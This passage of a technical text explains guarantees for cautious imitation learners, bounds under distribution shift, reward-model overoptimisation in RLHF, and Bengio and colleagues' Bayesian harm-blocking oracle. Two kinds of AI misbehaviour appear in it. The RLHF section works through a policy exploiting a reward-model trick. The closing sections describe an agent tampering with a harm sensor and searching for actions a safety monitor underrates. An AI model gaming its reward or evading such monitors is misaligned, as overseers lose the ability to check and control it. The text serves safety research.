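If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays among the kept models at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator is no more likely to choose a given action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Including the steps on which the demonstrator acts, an action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times its probability under the demonstrator, so each step at most doubles the probability of a bad event. Over ten steps, an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator has a probability of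 at most about one in a million, apart from the chance that the true model drops out.

For long runs, the guarantee depends on how quickly the need for help declines. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. They use this to bound the probability of any event within $t$ steps. As the demonstrator's probability $P$ of the event approaches zero, the bound shrinks roughly like $t^2s/\ln^3(1/P)$. The logarithm makes this extremely slow. With two actions, 1,000 equally weighted models and $\alpha/w=0.05$, the bound is below 1 only if $P$ is below $e^{-727{,}000}$, even for a single step.

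The imitator did much better in a toy experiment. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. With about half a million demonstrator models and $\alpha=10^{-14}$, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client left.

The theorem requires the list to contain the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. It also requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $w$, which the designer has to estimate. If $\alpha$ is much too small, the imitator considers many implausible models and asks for help too often.

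### When the inputs change

A hospital may use a model on patients who differ from those in the training data. If the true probabilities $p(y|x)$ stay the same and no kind of input becomes more than $W$ times as common, the average KL, or any other nonnegative error, grows by at most a factor of $W$. For example, if patients over 80 make up 1 per cent of the old population and half of the new one, $W$ is 50. If an average KL of 0.001 comes entirely from these patients, as it may, their average is 0.1 and the new overall average is 0.05. If the new population includes inputs that never occurred in the old one, $W$ is infinite and the old bound gives no guarantee.

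The relation between inputs and answers may change too. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for classification that allows both changes. Let $L_S$ be the error rate on the source, where the labelled data come from, and $L_T$ the error rate on the target, where the classifier will be used. For every $h$ in the class,

$$L_T(h)\le L_S(h)+D+\lambda,$$

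$$D=\max_{h,h'}\big|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\big|,\qquad\lambda=\min_{h}\,\big(L_S(h)+L_T(h)\big).$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a target case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on at most a fraction $L_S(h)+L_S(h^*)$ of source cases, and their rate of disagreement on the target is at most $D$ higher. Adding the target error of $h^*$ gives the bound.

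Estimating $D$ requires only unlabelled inputs from both populations. This is an advantage over the total variation distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For a class of VC dimension 10 and $\delta=0.05$, however, the theorem's allowance for estimation error is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each population and 0.069 with a million.

The term $\lambda$ depends on target labels, so we cannot estimate it from unlabelled data alone. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of patient ages, but the patients who return are exactly those over 50 at the first and those under 50 at the second. Then $D$ is zero, but a perfect rule for the first hospital is always wrong at the second. Every rule is right about a patient of a given age at exactly one of the two hospitals, so its two error rates sum to 1 and $\lambda=1$.

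A few labelled target cases help because the learner can then minimise a weighted average of the source and target error rates. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the target error has weight $u$, $D+\lambda$ enters the bound multiplied by $1-u$. A larger $u$ shrinks this term but makes the result depend more on the small target sample, which adds random error.

More recent work replaces $\lambda$ with other assumptions. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, assume that a model's expected loss is the same in both populations for cases that match on every relevant variable, and that the density ratio between the populations is finite. Reweighting the source data would then give the target loss exactly if all the variables were observed. But a language model works with a numerical representation of the text, which omits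 some of the text's content and everything outside the text, such as facts about the writer.

Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimated target loss by

$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical size of the variation in loss that the representation leaves unexplained, and $\nu$, the root mean square of the density ratio computed from the representation. The analyst must assume values for the other three factors, which describe how strongly the omitted variables affect the loss and the density ratio, and how far the two effects coincide. Suppose the omitted variables explain 9 per cent of the remaining variance in the loss and raise the mean square of the density ratio by 9 per cent. With $\sigma=0.5$, $\nu=2$ and $\rho$ at its maximum of 1, the error is at most 0.09. The analyst can compare the values assumed for the three factors with the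 effects of observed variables, but cannot check them directly without target labels.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Optimisation can greatly shift the distribution of answers even when the prompts stay the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences how to score answers, and training then changes the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Answers that the reward model overrates therefore become more common.

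Suppose that 1 per cent of the original language model's answers are excellent, with a true reward of 0.9, and nearly all the others have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores all of these correctly. But one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that gets a score of 1, although its true reward is 0. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001, but a language model that maximises the score produces only answers containing the trick. Its regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy, is 0.9.

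A common safeguard subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new and the original language model from the expected score. The optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales. In the example, this gives:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 0.1 | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.828 |
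| 0.02 | 0.960 | 0.362 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.004 |

For scores between 0 and 1, the penalty prevents any answer from becoming more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common as before. The gap between score and true reward is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reward model's average absolute error on the original answers. With an average error of 0.0001, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 if $\beta$ is at least 0.161. This guarantee is cautious here, because the true reward is higher at $\beta=0.05$. But one cannot tell from the score alone where the true reward starts to fall.

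Best-of-$N$ sampling also limits the shift, since it makes no answer more than $N$ times as common. With 100 draws, the chance of getting a trick is 1 per cent.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a more general bound. If $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and answers used to train the reward model and $D_\pi$ is the distribution that the new language model produces, then

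$$|\text{expected score}-\text{expected true reward}|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D_{\text{train}})}\times\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on }D_{\text{train}}}.$$

For the policy that produces only tricks, in their original proportions, the two factors are 100 and 0.01. Their product is 1, which equals the gap between the policy's score and its true reward. The bound is as tight as a bound of this form can be, but this does not prove that optimisation usually goes this badly. Tang and colleagues note that comparisons between pairs of answers do not usually reveal the mean squared error. Testing the new model on more prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error, but collecting preferences on answers closer to the new model's can reduce the first factor.

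*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that some regret is unavoidable by constructing problems in which a learner has to guess the better of two actions in many contexts. For every learner, some true reward makes the expected regret at least a quarter of the largest regret possible in the construction.

The evidence on how often low prediction error leads to bad decisions is less clear. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) studies world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a planner can choose among them. In an exploratory comparison on one task, the training methods based on squared error had the lowest prediction error on one measure but the highest regret. A replication with hypotheses fixed in advance found the same ordering of errors, but its interval for the difference in regret included zero, so the effect on decisions remains unconfirmed.

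### Bounding the probability of harm in each case

Averaging over plausible theories can understate a danger. Suppose ten theories are equally likely, and the probability of harm is 0.5 under one of them and zero under the other nine. The average forecast is 0.05, which is ten times too low if the theory that predicts harm is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A program could compute that theory's forecast of harm before each action and block the action if the forecast is too high. The resulting bounds apply to each case, not only to the average.

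One theorem for independent observations concerns the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, this theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, which depends on the unknown truth.

A second result has an explicit confidence level and allows observations to depend on each other and on earlier actions. Suppose the true theory is on a countable list and has prior probability $w$. The reciprocal of its posterior probability never increases on average, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the posterior never falls below $\delta w$. At every time and in every context, it follows that

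$$\text{true probability of harm}\le\frac{1}{\delta w}\,\max_i\,\big(\text{posterior of theory }i\times\text{harm predicted by }i\big).$$

With 1,000 equally weighted theories and $\delta=0.05$, the factor in front is 20,000. Certifying a risk below 1 per cent then requires every theory that predicts certain harm to have a posterior probability of at most one in two million.

A tighter version selects plausible theories by the same rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm never exceeds those theories' highest forecast. In the example, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005.

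Bengio and colleagues tested this version in a simulated game with ten actions, up to 1,024 theories and at most 25 steps. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to zero, as the theorem requires, the program blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it seldom blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories' forecasts. At large $\alpha$, the program usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was one half.

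The guarantee also depends on what counts as harm. One theory may predict harm itself, while another predicts only whether a sensor records it. Their predictions match until the sensor fails, so data from before the failure cannot show which theory is right. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both remain among the plausible theories. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the program can block the first attempt.

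No realistic system can compute these posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate them, but the theorem does not cover the network's errors. An agent searching for high-reward actions that the program will allow may find the cases where the network underestimates the risk, much as training against a reward model finds answers that the reward model overrates.
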